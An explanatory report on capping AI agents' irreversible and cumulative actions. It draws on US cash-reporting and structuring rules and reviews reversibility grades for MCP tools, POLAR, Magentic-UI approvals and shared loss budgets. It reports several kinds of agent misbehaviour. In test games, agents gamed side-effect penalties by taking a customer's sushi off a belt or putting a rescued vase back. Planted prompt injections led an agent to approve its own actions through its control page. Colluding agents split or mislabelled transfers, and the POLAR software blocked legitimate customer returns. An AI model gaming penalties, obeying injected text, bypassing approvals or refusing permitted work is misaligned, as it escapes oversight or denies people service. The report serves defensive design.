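American banks must file a *currency transaction report* with the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. If banks looked at each deposit separately, a customer could avoid a report by depositing $6,000 twice. The federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) prevents this by making a bank treat several transactions as one when the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day and the bank knows the transactions are "by or on behalf of" the same person. All of the bank's US branches count as one institution.

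Suppose a café owner deposits $4,000 at a bank's Main Street branch on Monday morning, $3,500 at its Station Road branch at noon, and $3,000 at Main Street that afternoon. Whether the bank has to file a report depends on which deposits it adds together.

| Aggregation rule | Largest total | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| Count each deposit separately | $4,000 | No |
| Add deposits at the same branch | $7,000 | No |
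| Add deposits at every branch that day | $10,500 | Yes |

US law uses the last of these, so the bank must report the deposits if it knows that they are all for the same person. Small changes to the facts can change the result:

- If the café's manager makes the noon deposit for the owner, it still counts towards the owner's total.
- If the owner makes the last deposit on Tuesday, Monday's total is only $7,500 and the bank files no report.
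- If the owner makes the first two deposits over the weekend and the third on Monday, all three count as Monday's. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), banks treat night, weekend and holiday deposits as arriving on the next business day.
- If the owner withdraws $3,000 in the afternoon instead of depositing it, neither cash in ($7,500) nor cash out ($3,000) exceeds the threshold.
- If the owner takes the last $3,000 to a different bank, neither bank's total exceeds the threshold.

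The last case resembles an agent with several wallets, each with its own limit. When someone crosses the line, the bank still accepts the money and only sends the government a report. A rule like this would not have helped Knight, because it only helps investigators afterwards.

Somebody who knows the rule can still deposit $9,000 a day, so Congress created a separate offence called *structuring*. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers people who act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, for example by causing a bank not to file a report. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as when the person is also breaking another US law.

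Suppose two people each deposit $9,000 a day for three days. One owns a restaurant that takes in $9,000 in cash a day. The other started with $27,000 and split it to avoid a report. The deposits look the same, and neither person's daily total requires a report, but only the second person has committed the offence.

### One actor, one period, and intent

Both financial rules require someone to decide which actions belong to the same actor, which a per-action limit does not. Under the market access rule, a broker sets a limit for each of its direct customers. If a customer is itself a broker with 1,000 clients, the first broker needs only one limit for their combined orders.

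The cash rule's phrase "by or on behalf of" can be harder to apply. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that administers the rule, considered a man who owned three separately incorporated businesses. It said that whether to combine their transactions depends on all the facts and circumstances. All three businesses' payroll came out of one account, and later FinCEN guidance noted that the owner regularly used money from one account to pay the other businesses' expenses. Facts like these suggest that the businesses were not operating separately.

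The phrase "on behalf of" is a good model for counting a total across all of a company's agents, because a company can create another agent in seconds. But the bank only has to combine transactions that it knows are connected. A company can connect its agents' transactions automatically by giving each agent an identity that links it to its principal, and by having the payment service refuse requests without one.

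The choice of period is partly a matter of convenience. A bank's business day is the day on which it routinely posts transactions to accounts, according to BankersOnline's *Bank Secrecy Basics, Part 6 Multiple Transactions*. For a casino, the rule FindLaw reproduces uses a "gaming day". Both have the same weakness as a daily total that resets at midnight. The market access rule doesn't specify a period for its total because it concerns how much the broker could lose on the orders it has sent.

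Shops and other businesses that receive cash follow a different rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), they must combine "2 or more related transactions". If someone pays a car dealer $6,000 in cash on Monday and $6,000 on Thursday for the same car, the dealer must count $12,000. Companies could add this method to their agents' spending limits. An agent that pays a $20,000 invoice at $500 a day for forty days never exceeds a limit of $5,000 in 24 hours, but software that adds up payments by invoice number would flag the invoice once the running total passed $5,000. It would miss a supplier that issued forty separate invoices, so the company should also total payments by supplier.

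Intent does not affect the total under either financial rule. Intent matters only for structuring, where it distinguishes a criminal from a restaurant owner with regular takings. A ceiling for agents should also count actions regardless of purpose, because an agent can split an action unintentionally, just as nobody at Knight intended the trades. An agent's purpose would be hard for software to establish, and the threat of prison does not deter a program. A separate rule on intent is still useful for employees, since a manager could tell an agent to keep every payment below $500. A series of $490 payments would not prove that this happened, but it would be a good reason to ask.

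### A threshold that may rise with a customer's record

In September 2026, the US government was considering relaxing its cash reporting rules. *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel the administration was moving in that direction. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that the Treasury might consider how long a bank has known a customer.

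A cash-reporting threshold that rose with the length of a customer's relationship with the bank would be like a permission that widens with an agent's record, which a fixed ceiling rules out. The case for a rising threshold is stronger in cash reporting, because the bank accepts the deposit either way and a higher threshold only means fewer reports, while a higher limit for an agent increases the possible loss.

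Thresholds can vary without depending on anyone's record. The usual threshold for reporting cash transactions is still $10,000, but the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes a temporary order that requires reports from $1,000. It applies to businesses such as cheque cashers and money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico, from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. Setting a lower limit for an agent's blockchain transfers than for its card payments works the same way.

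### Harms that do not add up

Both rules rely on being able to add dollars from different transactions. Even with money, someone has to decide whether opposite transactions cancel out. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion, which is a *gross* position of $6.65 billion if the two are added and a *net* position of $350 million if one is subtracted from the other. Knight lost more than its entire net position because the shares it bought and the shares it sold were in different companies, and their prices didn't move together. Knight was right to set the 33 Account's $2 million limit on the gross position. The cash rule also avoids netting by totaling deposits and withdrawals separately.

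Other harms are harder to add up. Suppose an agent deletes a database on Monday and its only backup on Tuesday. Either deletion alone would have been recoverable, so their separate harms add up to almost nothing, but together they destroy the data. Contracts can combine in a similar way. A bakery can safely promise to buy all its flour from one supplier, but if its agent makes the same promise to a second supplier the next day, the bakery has to break one of the promises.

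Publicity causes the opposite problem, because adding up the readers of each post can overstate how many people were reached. Two posts with 10,000 readers each might reach 20,000 people or the same 10,000 twice. The size of the audience also doesn't determine the harm. A false claim about a company could do more damage if one journalist reads it than if 10,000 uninterested people do.

Any running total of AI agents' actions, including the irreversibility budget that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose, therefore needs a unit that it makes sense to add up. A company can keep separate totals for money, unsolicited messages and the cost of leaving contracts, since each adds up reasonably well. For actions that become dangerous in combination, it can check each new action against what its agents have already done. For example, before an agent deletes a backup, the storage system could check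 that the original still exists and that no agent has asked to delete it.

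## Grading 536 tools by whether their effects can be undone

Deleting a backup does little lasting harm while the original still exists, so a measure of harm has to depend on what people can still do afterwards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a measure for agents that learn by earning points. The agent loses points when it makes states of the world harder to reach. Two designs from 2026 apply a similar idea to tool calls, one by grading each tool in advance and the other by searching for a way to reverse each call.

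### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

At each step, the agent's score is:

task reward − β × *d*

Here β sets how much side effects matter, and *d* measures the damage. Software calculates *d* by comparing the present state with a *baseline*, the state it treats as undamaged:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(present, *s*), 0)

*N* is the number of possible states, and the sum covers every state *s*. *R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the agent could get from *x* to *s*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there eventually and 0 if it can't. Another version gives distant states lower scores, so one ten steps away might score 0.90. The formula takes the larger of the difference and zero so that newly reachable states don't cancel out lost ones. In the simplest version, *d* is therefore the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the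 baseline but no longer can.

Suppose a robot can stand in any of ten places in a room, and a vase on its shortest path is either whole or broken. That makes 20 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all of them, since it can always break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only ten, so *d* is 0.5. If β is 10, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points. The robot will therefore walk around the vase if the detour loses it only 2 points. It would still break eggs for an omelette worth 50 points, because *d* cannot exceed 1, so the penalty cannot exceed 10.

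A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, penalises one broken vase as heavily as a hundred. Relative reachability penalises the hundred more, but not by much. Breaking one vase makes half the states unreachable, breaking two makes three quarters unreachable, and breaking ten makes 99.9% unreachable, so breaking an eleventh adds almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could correct some of this.

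The measure works well for the backup. There are four states, depending on whether the original and the backup each exist. If the agent deletes one copy, it can recreate it from the other, so all four states remain reachable and *d* is zero. If it deletes both, it can reach only one state and *d* is 0.75. The second deletion gets the whole penalty, whichever copy the agent deletes first.

### Choosing the baseline

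The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. In one test game that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

Another baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the reward for taking the customer's food but creates a different problem. In a second game, the agent earns points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the measure, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt.

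The solution is to reset the baseline at every step to the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. For the robot, the baseline is then the room with the vase still whole, and the penalty applies once. Some harm takes longer to appear, such as when an agent puts a vase on a belt and it breaks two steps later, so the software also simulates what would happen next from both the actual state and the baseline. The agent then avoided both kinds of bad behaviour. But this method can still miss harm when doing nothing is dangerous. If a car would crash whenever its driving agent did nothing, spilling coffee in the car would incur no penalty.

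The exact calculation is also impractical outside small games, because it compares every pair of states. Twenty states make 400 pairs, but a database with 1,000 yes-or-no entries has more than 10<sup>300</sup> states. And unlike a fixed ceiling, a penalty lets the agent do any amount of damage if the reward is large enough.

### Five grades

Waghmare and Sufi grade tools by judgement instead of calculating reachability. Their Reversibility Classes cover tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common technical standard. An MCP server is a program that offers related tools, such as those for managing files. The examples below come from their registry, a public list of graded tools.

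| Grade | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Saving a new version of code in git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that reaches a state the principal accepts | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
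| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action must meet three conditions to count as exactly restorable:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
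- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

For example, an agent might remove an employee's access to a system that logs the old permissions. The log meets the first condition, but the action fails the second if only an administrator can restore access.

An ungraded tool gets R4 unless its maker has labelled it and the company trusts that label. The grade can also depend on the details of a call, since a database tool may read data in one call and delete it in the next. Waghmare and Sufi lower a grade only when a call matches a narrow, known form. For example, a database command beginning with SELECT usually reads data but can also trigger a function that changes it, so they don't assume the command is harmless.

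Companies can adjust a grade for their own systems if they record the reason. They can lower a file edit to R1 by saving a copy first, but the original grade applies again if the copy fails. They can never lower the grade of a disclosure this way, because a saved copy can't undo what people have learned. Grades also go out of date. A grade for deleting a Railway volume would have done so in May 2026, when Railway extended its recovery window.

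The grades don't fully account for notifications. Sending a message to outsiders is R4, but if a change to data also notifies people, only the change determines the grade. An agent's edit to a project page could automatically email 500 subscribers and still count as R1 if someone could restore the old text. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Until that guidance exists, a company should count such emails towards a separate limit on messages.

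### How far to trust the registry

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. It grades 333 of the tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. By default, the accompanying software prompts for approval at R2 and above, which would cover 172 of the tools, or 32%. All these grades are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of them. He rated 148 and left two payment tools unrated because he lacked evidence about how they worked. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The review was not independent, because for 139 of the ratings he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. Batch approval is open to the same inattention as approving an agent's requests. At least one suggestion was wrong, because it treated a browser search tool as harmless even though the tool has an option that writes a file.

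The disagreement was greatest for R1. Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 R1 grades and moved the other 30 tools to R2 or above, where the software would ask for approval. Of all 148 ratings, 38 would change whether the software asks. The review deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so a random sample of the registry would probably show fewer changes. But since the registry's two authors disagree about whether some tools need approval, a company should check the grades of the tools it uses most.

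Waghmare and Sufi also compared the registry with labels that the tools' makers supplied. MCP lets makers indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something and whether it reaches outside systems. The researchers converted these labels into grades for the 481 tools they could compare. The grades matched the registry's for 363 tools and differed for 118, partly because the makers' labels have no option for compensation and so never produce an R2.

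Using the labels instead of the registry would change the approval decision for 61 tools, adding an approval request for 41 and removing one for 20. Fourteen of those 20 are R4 in the registry, including ten whose makers had marked them as read-only. It isn't certain which label is right in each case, but an irreversible action that goes ahead by mistake is usually worse than an unnecessary request. MCP's specification warns against relying on such labels unless their source is trustworthy.

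### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

To see how the grades would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The recordings came from two sets of tests, one with office, travel and banking tasks and the other with simulated customer service. In 949 runs, the testers had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find, and the other 1,209 were ordinary.

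The attackers achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the goal to a specific action in 29 of them. They counted how many of those 29 actions would have triggered a request for approval. They also added a *session guard*. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval | Requests in ordinary runs | Share of calls in ordinary runs |
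|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 | 12.4% |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 | 21.6% |
| Grades with the session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 | 21.7% |
| The same, but treating web reading as an ordinary read | 18 of 29 | 1,891 | 21.6% |

The session guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simple rule on writing, with only nine more requests. But all 11 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an attacker can trick the agent into putting a password in the address it requests. Without that assumption, the grades caught the same number of attack actions as the simple rule. The result therefore supports guarding against leaks through web addresses more than it supports grading tools by reversibility.

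The grades also did not reduce the number of approvals, though the researchers had expected them to. Saving copies of files beforehand removed only one request from the ordinary runs, probably because most changes in these tests were to orders, bookings and accounts, which are difficult to restore exactly. An agent that mostly edits documents with a full version history would probably benefit more.

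No one approved or refused anything in the replay. The 29 of 29 result means the software would have requested a person's approval at the right moment, not that the person would have refused. The recordings also continued past each request, so they don't show whether agents would have finished their tasks.

### When undoing a mistake erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when an agent changes a file, another person edits it, and software then tries to undo the agent's change. They compared three methods on four versions of a test file:

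- **Restoring a snapshot** puts back the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work every time.
- **Restoring only an unchanged file** first checks whether anyone has edited the file since the agent did. If so, it leaves the file alone for a person to deal with.
- **A three-way merge** compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file. It removed the agent's change and kept the other person's when they were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file alone.

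For example, an agent rewrites the opening of a contract at 10:00, and a colleague corrects a price further down at 10:20. At 10:40, someone restores the 9:59 copy. This removes the agent's mistake but also the colleague's correction, so the company may send out the wrong price. Using the snapshot method repeats the error of the agent that took the sushi off the belt, which also treated the starting state as the goal. The better goal is the contract as it would now be if the agent had never edited it, including the colleague's correction.

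Database recovery can fail the same way. In another test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. This recovery would pass a check that only compares the system before and after. In git, the standard command for undoing the latest version removed a colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place.

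These tests were small, and the edits in them happened one after another. They still suggest that a grade becomes less reliable as people build on the action's result. An action that was R1 at 10:00 may be R3 by noon, because someone now has to separate the good changes from the bad ones. Undoing an action also needs its own approval rule, since an agent that restores an old copy without checking for later edits can do more damage than its first mistake.

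Recovery can also depend on the software people use, so no single grade for closing a browser tab would be right in every case. When the researchers closed a tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor disappeared in all three.

### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that, before an agent changes anything, looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change. The software refuses the agent's call if it can't find a good enough sequence.

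The search relies on a list, written by a person, of how to reverse each tool's effects. The software combines this list with the current state of the system, such as which bookings exist, and scores each step of a possible reversal. In the table, *w* is the list writer's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1.

| What the list records | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
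| The tool can reverse its own effect under a stated condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for it, with a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The tool uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The tool has an outside effect, such as sending an email | 0 |

Suppose an agent wants to change a hotel booking. Changing it back would cost a fee, which the list records as a loss of 0.1, and the writer's confidence is 0.9. The score is (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.80, so the software allows the change. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.72 and the software would block it.

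If a reversal takes several steps, its lowest score determines whether it passes. One impossible step blocks the call, but small losses don't accumulate, so a reversal with ten steps that each score 0.81 still passes. The software adds up the losses only to choose between reversals that have already passed. A budget over many actions would use such a total as a limit.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They measured task reward, an average score from 0 to 1, which POLAR raised in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For four of the six models, the airline score rose by 0.11 to 0.18. But scores often fell in the shop and with stronger models. The largest fall was for gpt-oss-120B in the shop, from 0.455 to 0.213.

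The gains may come from blocking changes rather than from searching for reversals. In a separate test with one model on the airline tasks, the researchers removed every entry from the list except exact reversals. The airline's tools have no exact reversals, so the software refused almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full list. Weaker agents may make so many wrong changes that blocking nearly every change helps.

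The 1,745 refused calls suggest why the shop did badly. In 52% of cases, the software found no acceptable reversal, and in nearly all the rest the tool had an outside effect. The shop's most frequently blocked tools handled returns and exchanges, which customers often have good reason to request. Refusing these requests makes the agent useless to those customers and may not prevent any harm. The test had no labels for which blocked calls were harmful, so it can't show how much damage POLAR prevented.

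A fixed ceiling should therefore usually require a person's approval for an irreversible action rather than block it outright. Kang and colleagues built a version that does this, but they had no reliable results for it. It checks for approval by looking for words such as "yes" or "ok" in the customer's recent messages, so a customer who typed "yes" to confirm an address might unknowingly authorise a return.

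POLAR has one practical advantage over a grade, which is that it gives a specific reason for each refusal and a specific plan for each approval, and an engineer can check both. But the plan is only a hypothesis, since the software never tests it. If the person who wrote the list forgot that a tool sends an email, the software may approve a call that nobody can undo.

### Approvals in Magentic-UI

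In *Magentic-UI*, an earlier system, developers label actions as always, maybe or never irreversible. "Always" and "never" work much like R4 and R0, but a language model judges the "maybe" cases. Waghmare and Sufi use written rules for such cases and keep the higher grade if no rule applies. This is more predictable but probably produces more unnecessary requests for approval.

The developers asked 12 people to try the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two preferred more approvals than strictly needed, and two thought the number was about right. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. The objection to approving cart additions makes sense, because emptying a cart is easy and the purchase happens only at the checkout. Several participants also wanted a third option, besides approving or rejecting,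 that let them change the plan.

A separate security test shows why the approval check has to be out of the agent's reach. With all protections on, none of 24 attack scenarios succeeded. When the developers disabled the protections, planted instructions led the agent to log into its own control page and approve its own actions.

### How often an agent would reach the line

Anthropic put irreversible calls at 0.8%, while the software in the replay by Waghmare and Sufi would have asked for approval on 21.7% of calls in ordinary runs. An agent that makes 500 calls a day would send a person four requests at the lower rate and about 109 at the higher one. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take two minutes a day or almost an hour.

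Much of the gap probably comes from what each figure measures. The replay counts compensable and hard-to-recover actions as well as irreversible ones, and most of its requests came from customer service, where agents constantly change orders and bookings. Anthropic's sample was weighted towards software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times in one task. Some of those calls may also have been simulations, which Anthropic could not distinguish from real actions. A company can't rely on either figure and should count the calls in its own logs before deciding where to draw the line.

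Anthropic found that 80% of these calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. This is worrying because a long, complex task gives an agent more chances to do something irreversible.

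Involving a person doesn't guarantee a careful decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue among users of Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests, though most are probably for safe, routine commands.

Like the rejection rates that IMDA suggests tracking, this figure doesn't measure on its own how well people review requests. Suppose reviewers reject 30 of 1,000 requests, for an approval rate of 97%. If 30 requests were bad, they may have caught every one, but if 60 were bad, they missed at least half. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting clearly wrong but harmless requests and recording how often reviewers reject them.

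In Anthropic's solution, software checks each call and interrupts the user only when one looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. This became the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic reports that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, though the company was evaluating its own product. Fewer interruptions should help people take the remaining ones seriously. But a company that uses it still needs a separate limit in ordinary code for the actions that would harm it most.

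## Fifty purchasing agents: when permitted actions exceed the total

A company can check every tool call correctly and still lose more than it can afford if many of its agents respond to the same news. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulate a company with fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and a separate limit restricts how often it can order. The company tolerates up to $250,000 of exposure (losses it could not recover) per trading day. Then a supplier's price alert gives every agent a good reason to buy immediately.

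The simulation runs for 1,000 steps. Each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order in each step, except in the 50 steps after the alert, when the chance is 5%. On average, the fifty agents propose about 125 orders in those 50 steps and 24 in the rest of the simulation. A typical order is about $15,000, so the $50,000 cap rarely applies, but 149 such orders total more than $2.2 million.

### Charging for the loss that remains

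The company wouldn't lose all of that money, because it could cancel some orders and return or resell some goods. In the simulation, it recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the share varies by order. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's *irreversibility budget* charges each order for its residual loss. To allow for bad luck, the charge is the 95th percentile of that loss, which only one order in twenty would exceed. That is 52% of the order's value, about twice the average loss of 25%.

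A $15,000 order therefore counts as $7,800 against the $250,000 budget, which leaves room for about 32 such orders. Together they cost $480,000, and the company would expect to lose a quarter of that, $120,000, which is 48% of the loss it can tolerate. The rest is a margin for orders that go worse than average, but keeping that margin means turning down purchases the company could probably have afforded.

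A $250,000 cap on the full price of orders would also be safe, but it would allow only 16 orders. In a test that mixed refundable and final purchases, the budget allowed 1.8 times as much purchase value as a full-price cap. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the purchases became more alike.

### Reserving before acting

The agents don't set their own charges. A registry identifies each action from the tool the agent calls and the form of its request, and a pricing service looks up the charge. If the registry has no match for an action, the service uses the highest charge that could apply.

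The software keeps one ledger for the agent, one for its workflow (the business process it belongs to) and one for the owner. When an agent proposes an order, the software takes these steps:

1. It gets the charge from the pricing service.
2. It adds the charge to what each of the three ledgers has already reserved or spent.
3. If any total exceeds that ledger's budget, it refuses the order and leaves all three ledgers unchanged.
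4. If all three have room, it reserves the charge in each of them, and the agent can place the order.
5. It confirms the reservation when the order goes through, or releases it if the agent cancels.

Suppose an agent has ordered nothing all day and its workflow is well within budget, but the owner's ledger is already at $245,000. A $7,800 charge would bring that ledger to $252,800, so the software refuses the order even though the agent's own record shows no problem.

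Steps 2 to 4 have to happen as one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise, if the owner's ledger has $8,000 left and two agents check it at the same moment, each finds room for a $7,800 purchase. If both then reserve the money, the ledger is $7,600 over budget. Counting at the moment of sending also follows the market access rule for stockbrokers.

### What happened in the simulation

With only the separate limits, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. Its average exposure was 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the shared budget, it never exceeded the tolerance in 300 runs, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.3% at the 95% confidence level.

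Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then changed the number of agents and kept the tolerance at $250,000.

| Agents | Exposure with separate limits | Exposure with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The ratio reaches 48 because twenty times as many agents produce twenty times the exposure, while the company's tolerance for loss is held fixed. A company large enough to need 1,000 purchasing agents could probably tolerate a larger loss, and if its tolerance also grew twentyfold, the ratio would stay at 2.4. The higher ratio is a risk for a company that keeps adding agents without reconsidering its limits.

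The shared budget also limited how much agents could move by splitting charges. In one test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in pieces smaller than the cap. The separate limits let all of it through, and total exposure rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces, because ten charges of $780 use as much of the budget as one charge of $7,800. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000. The budget cannot distinguish theft from purchases, so it limits the amount stolen but does not prevent theft.

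A *circuit breaker*, which halts all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance, did worse. With instant information, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When losses took 50 steps to appear, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance, nearly as bad as having no shared control. Knight Capital's monitoring tool had the same weakness.

Dividing the total in advance, as brokers may do across exchanges, would work badly here. Each of the fifty agents would get $5,000, less than the $7,800 charge for one typical order, so the company would stay within its total but its agents could buy very little.

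### When the charges are wrong

All these results come from a simulation with constructed prices. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler assumed how much the company recovers from each order and calculated the charges from that assumption. The budget's perfect record therefore mostly confirms that the ledger works when the charges are right. A real company would have to estimate its charges from past orders, and the ledger guarantees only that the declared charges stay within the budget. The tests with wrong charges tell us more about how the design might fail in practice.

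When the software charged half the correct amount, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, which led to almost the same failure rate, 33%. In both cases the expected loss is about 0.96 of the tolerance, so a run with slightly worse luck than average can exceed it. When the software charged four times the correct amount, agents completed only 5% of their proposed purchases by value. A company would quickly notice that its agents could buy almost nothing, but it might not notice undercharging until it had losses, so it should set charges too high when in doubt.

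Mislabelled actions did more damage. When colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The registry should prevent agents from choosing their own labels, but people can mislabel a tool when writing it. Such mistakes are likely, since Sufi disagreed with about half of the R0 to R4 grades he reviewed.

Linked losses are harder to fix because they can occur even when every label is correct. The charges assume that one order's recovery is independent of another's, so that good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. But if fifty agents buy the same goods after the same alert and later try to return or resell them together, they may all recover less. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler reduced average recovery during a burst of such orders from 75% to 25%, the company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, while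 the ledger still showed it within budget. If all 32 permitted orders came from such a burst, the expected loss would be $360,000, three times the usual figure.

Raising the charges during a burst helps only if the software detects the burst almost immediately. With a five-step delay, the company still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than no detection. The agents propose about 2.5 orders per step during the burst. If routine orders have already used a third of the budget, the burst uses up the rest in fewer than nine steps.

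A 95th-percentile charge also doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. Suppose an action usually costs nothing but has a 4% chance of losing $1 million. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the budget would allow any number of these actions. Twenty of them, if independent, have a 56% chance of causing at least one $1 million loss. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge this general weakness and note that their design could use *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. For this action, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is $800,000, so a $250,000 budget would block it.

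### When the budget runs out

The budget allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders in the burst. The burst used up the budget, so agents could not place even routine orders until the next period. A real company could run out of an essential part because other agents had spent the day's budget on a temporary bargain. An attacker could also block orders by reserving the whole budget and buying nothing, so reservations need to expire.

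Doubling the budget would leave more room after a burst, but exposure would exceed the tolerance in a third of runs, as above. Giving each workflow its own budget worked better. In a test where one workflow misbehaved, capping each workflow at 60% of the owner's budget raised the share of its work that a well-behaved workflow could complete from 48% to 89%.

People can also approve further orders once the budget is spent. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 approvals in each period restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure. The approved orders count against a separate, audited allowance, so the ordinary budget stays the same and the total can still have a fixed ceiling. The simulation didn't account for reviewers getting tired or making mistakes. At five minutes each, 50 careful approvals would take more than four hours.

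### Evidence from recorded runs

The simulation assumes that a shared trigger makes many agents act alike. To test this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. About 22% of the tool calls had an external effect, such as a payment, a deletion or a message.

The τ-bench comparison treated repeated attempts at the same task as a group of separate agents. The task largely determined which external action the agents took. The AgentDojo comparison looked at agents that were doing different work but encountered the same prompt injection. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered a given injection took the same external action, and the share never fell below 48%.

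The AgentDojo result is the stronger evidence because its agents converged despite having different tasks, whereas agents that receive the same customer request will naturally tend to issue the same refund. However, each run tested one agent separately, and none involved real money. The runs support the assumption that agents *act* alike but don't show how much a company could recover when they do, which is what caused the failures in 59% of runs. The July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, is evidence that large groups of agents can act together outside a simulation.

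### Adding up irreversibility scores

*The Controllability Trap*, the proposal for military agents, adds up scores for how irreversible each action is. The commander sets the budget for each mission and decides whether to replenish it. The proposal also sets a shared budget for groups of agents. In its example, eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing each have a budget of 5 and share a budget of 25. Their individual budgets add up to 40, so the shared budget can stop the group while each drone is still within its own limit. The shared budget plays the same role as the owner's ledger in the purchasing simulation.

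In the example, an adversary feeds the drones false sensor readings. The commander tells them to ignore the false target, but one drone only partly complies. The software then freezes all the budgets and restricts the drones to reversible actions until the commander corrects the drone. A company could likewise freeze its agents' budgets whenever it suspects prompt injection, even if the total is still low. The drone scenario is an illustration, not an experiment.

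Mohammadi and Bindschaedler object that simple addition suits a few closely supervised agents better than a large fleet where actions are split or mislabelled and losses are linked. The objection is fair, although their own charges also failed when losses were linked. Splitting also affects the score differently from a charge in dollars. If every payment scores 0.5, dividing one payment into ten raises the total from 0.5 to 5, so the agent reaches its limit sooner. An agent that uploads 500 payments in one file, however, might use only 0.5.

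### Pricing each action

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) borrows from insurance. The price of an action is the difference between two risks:

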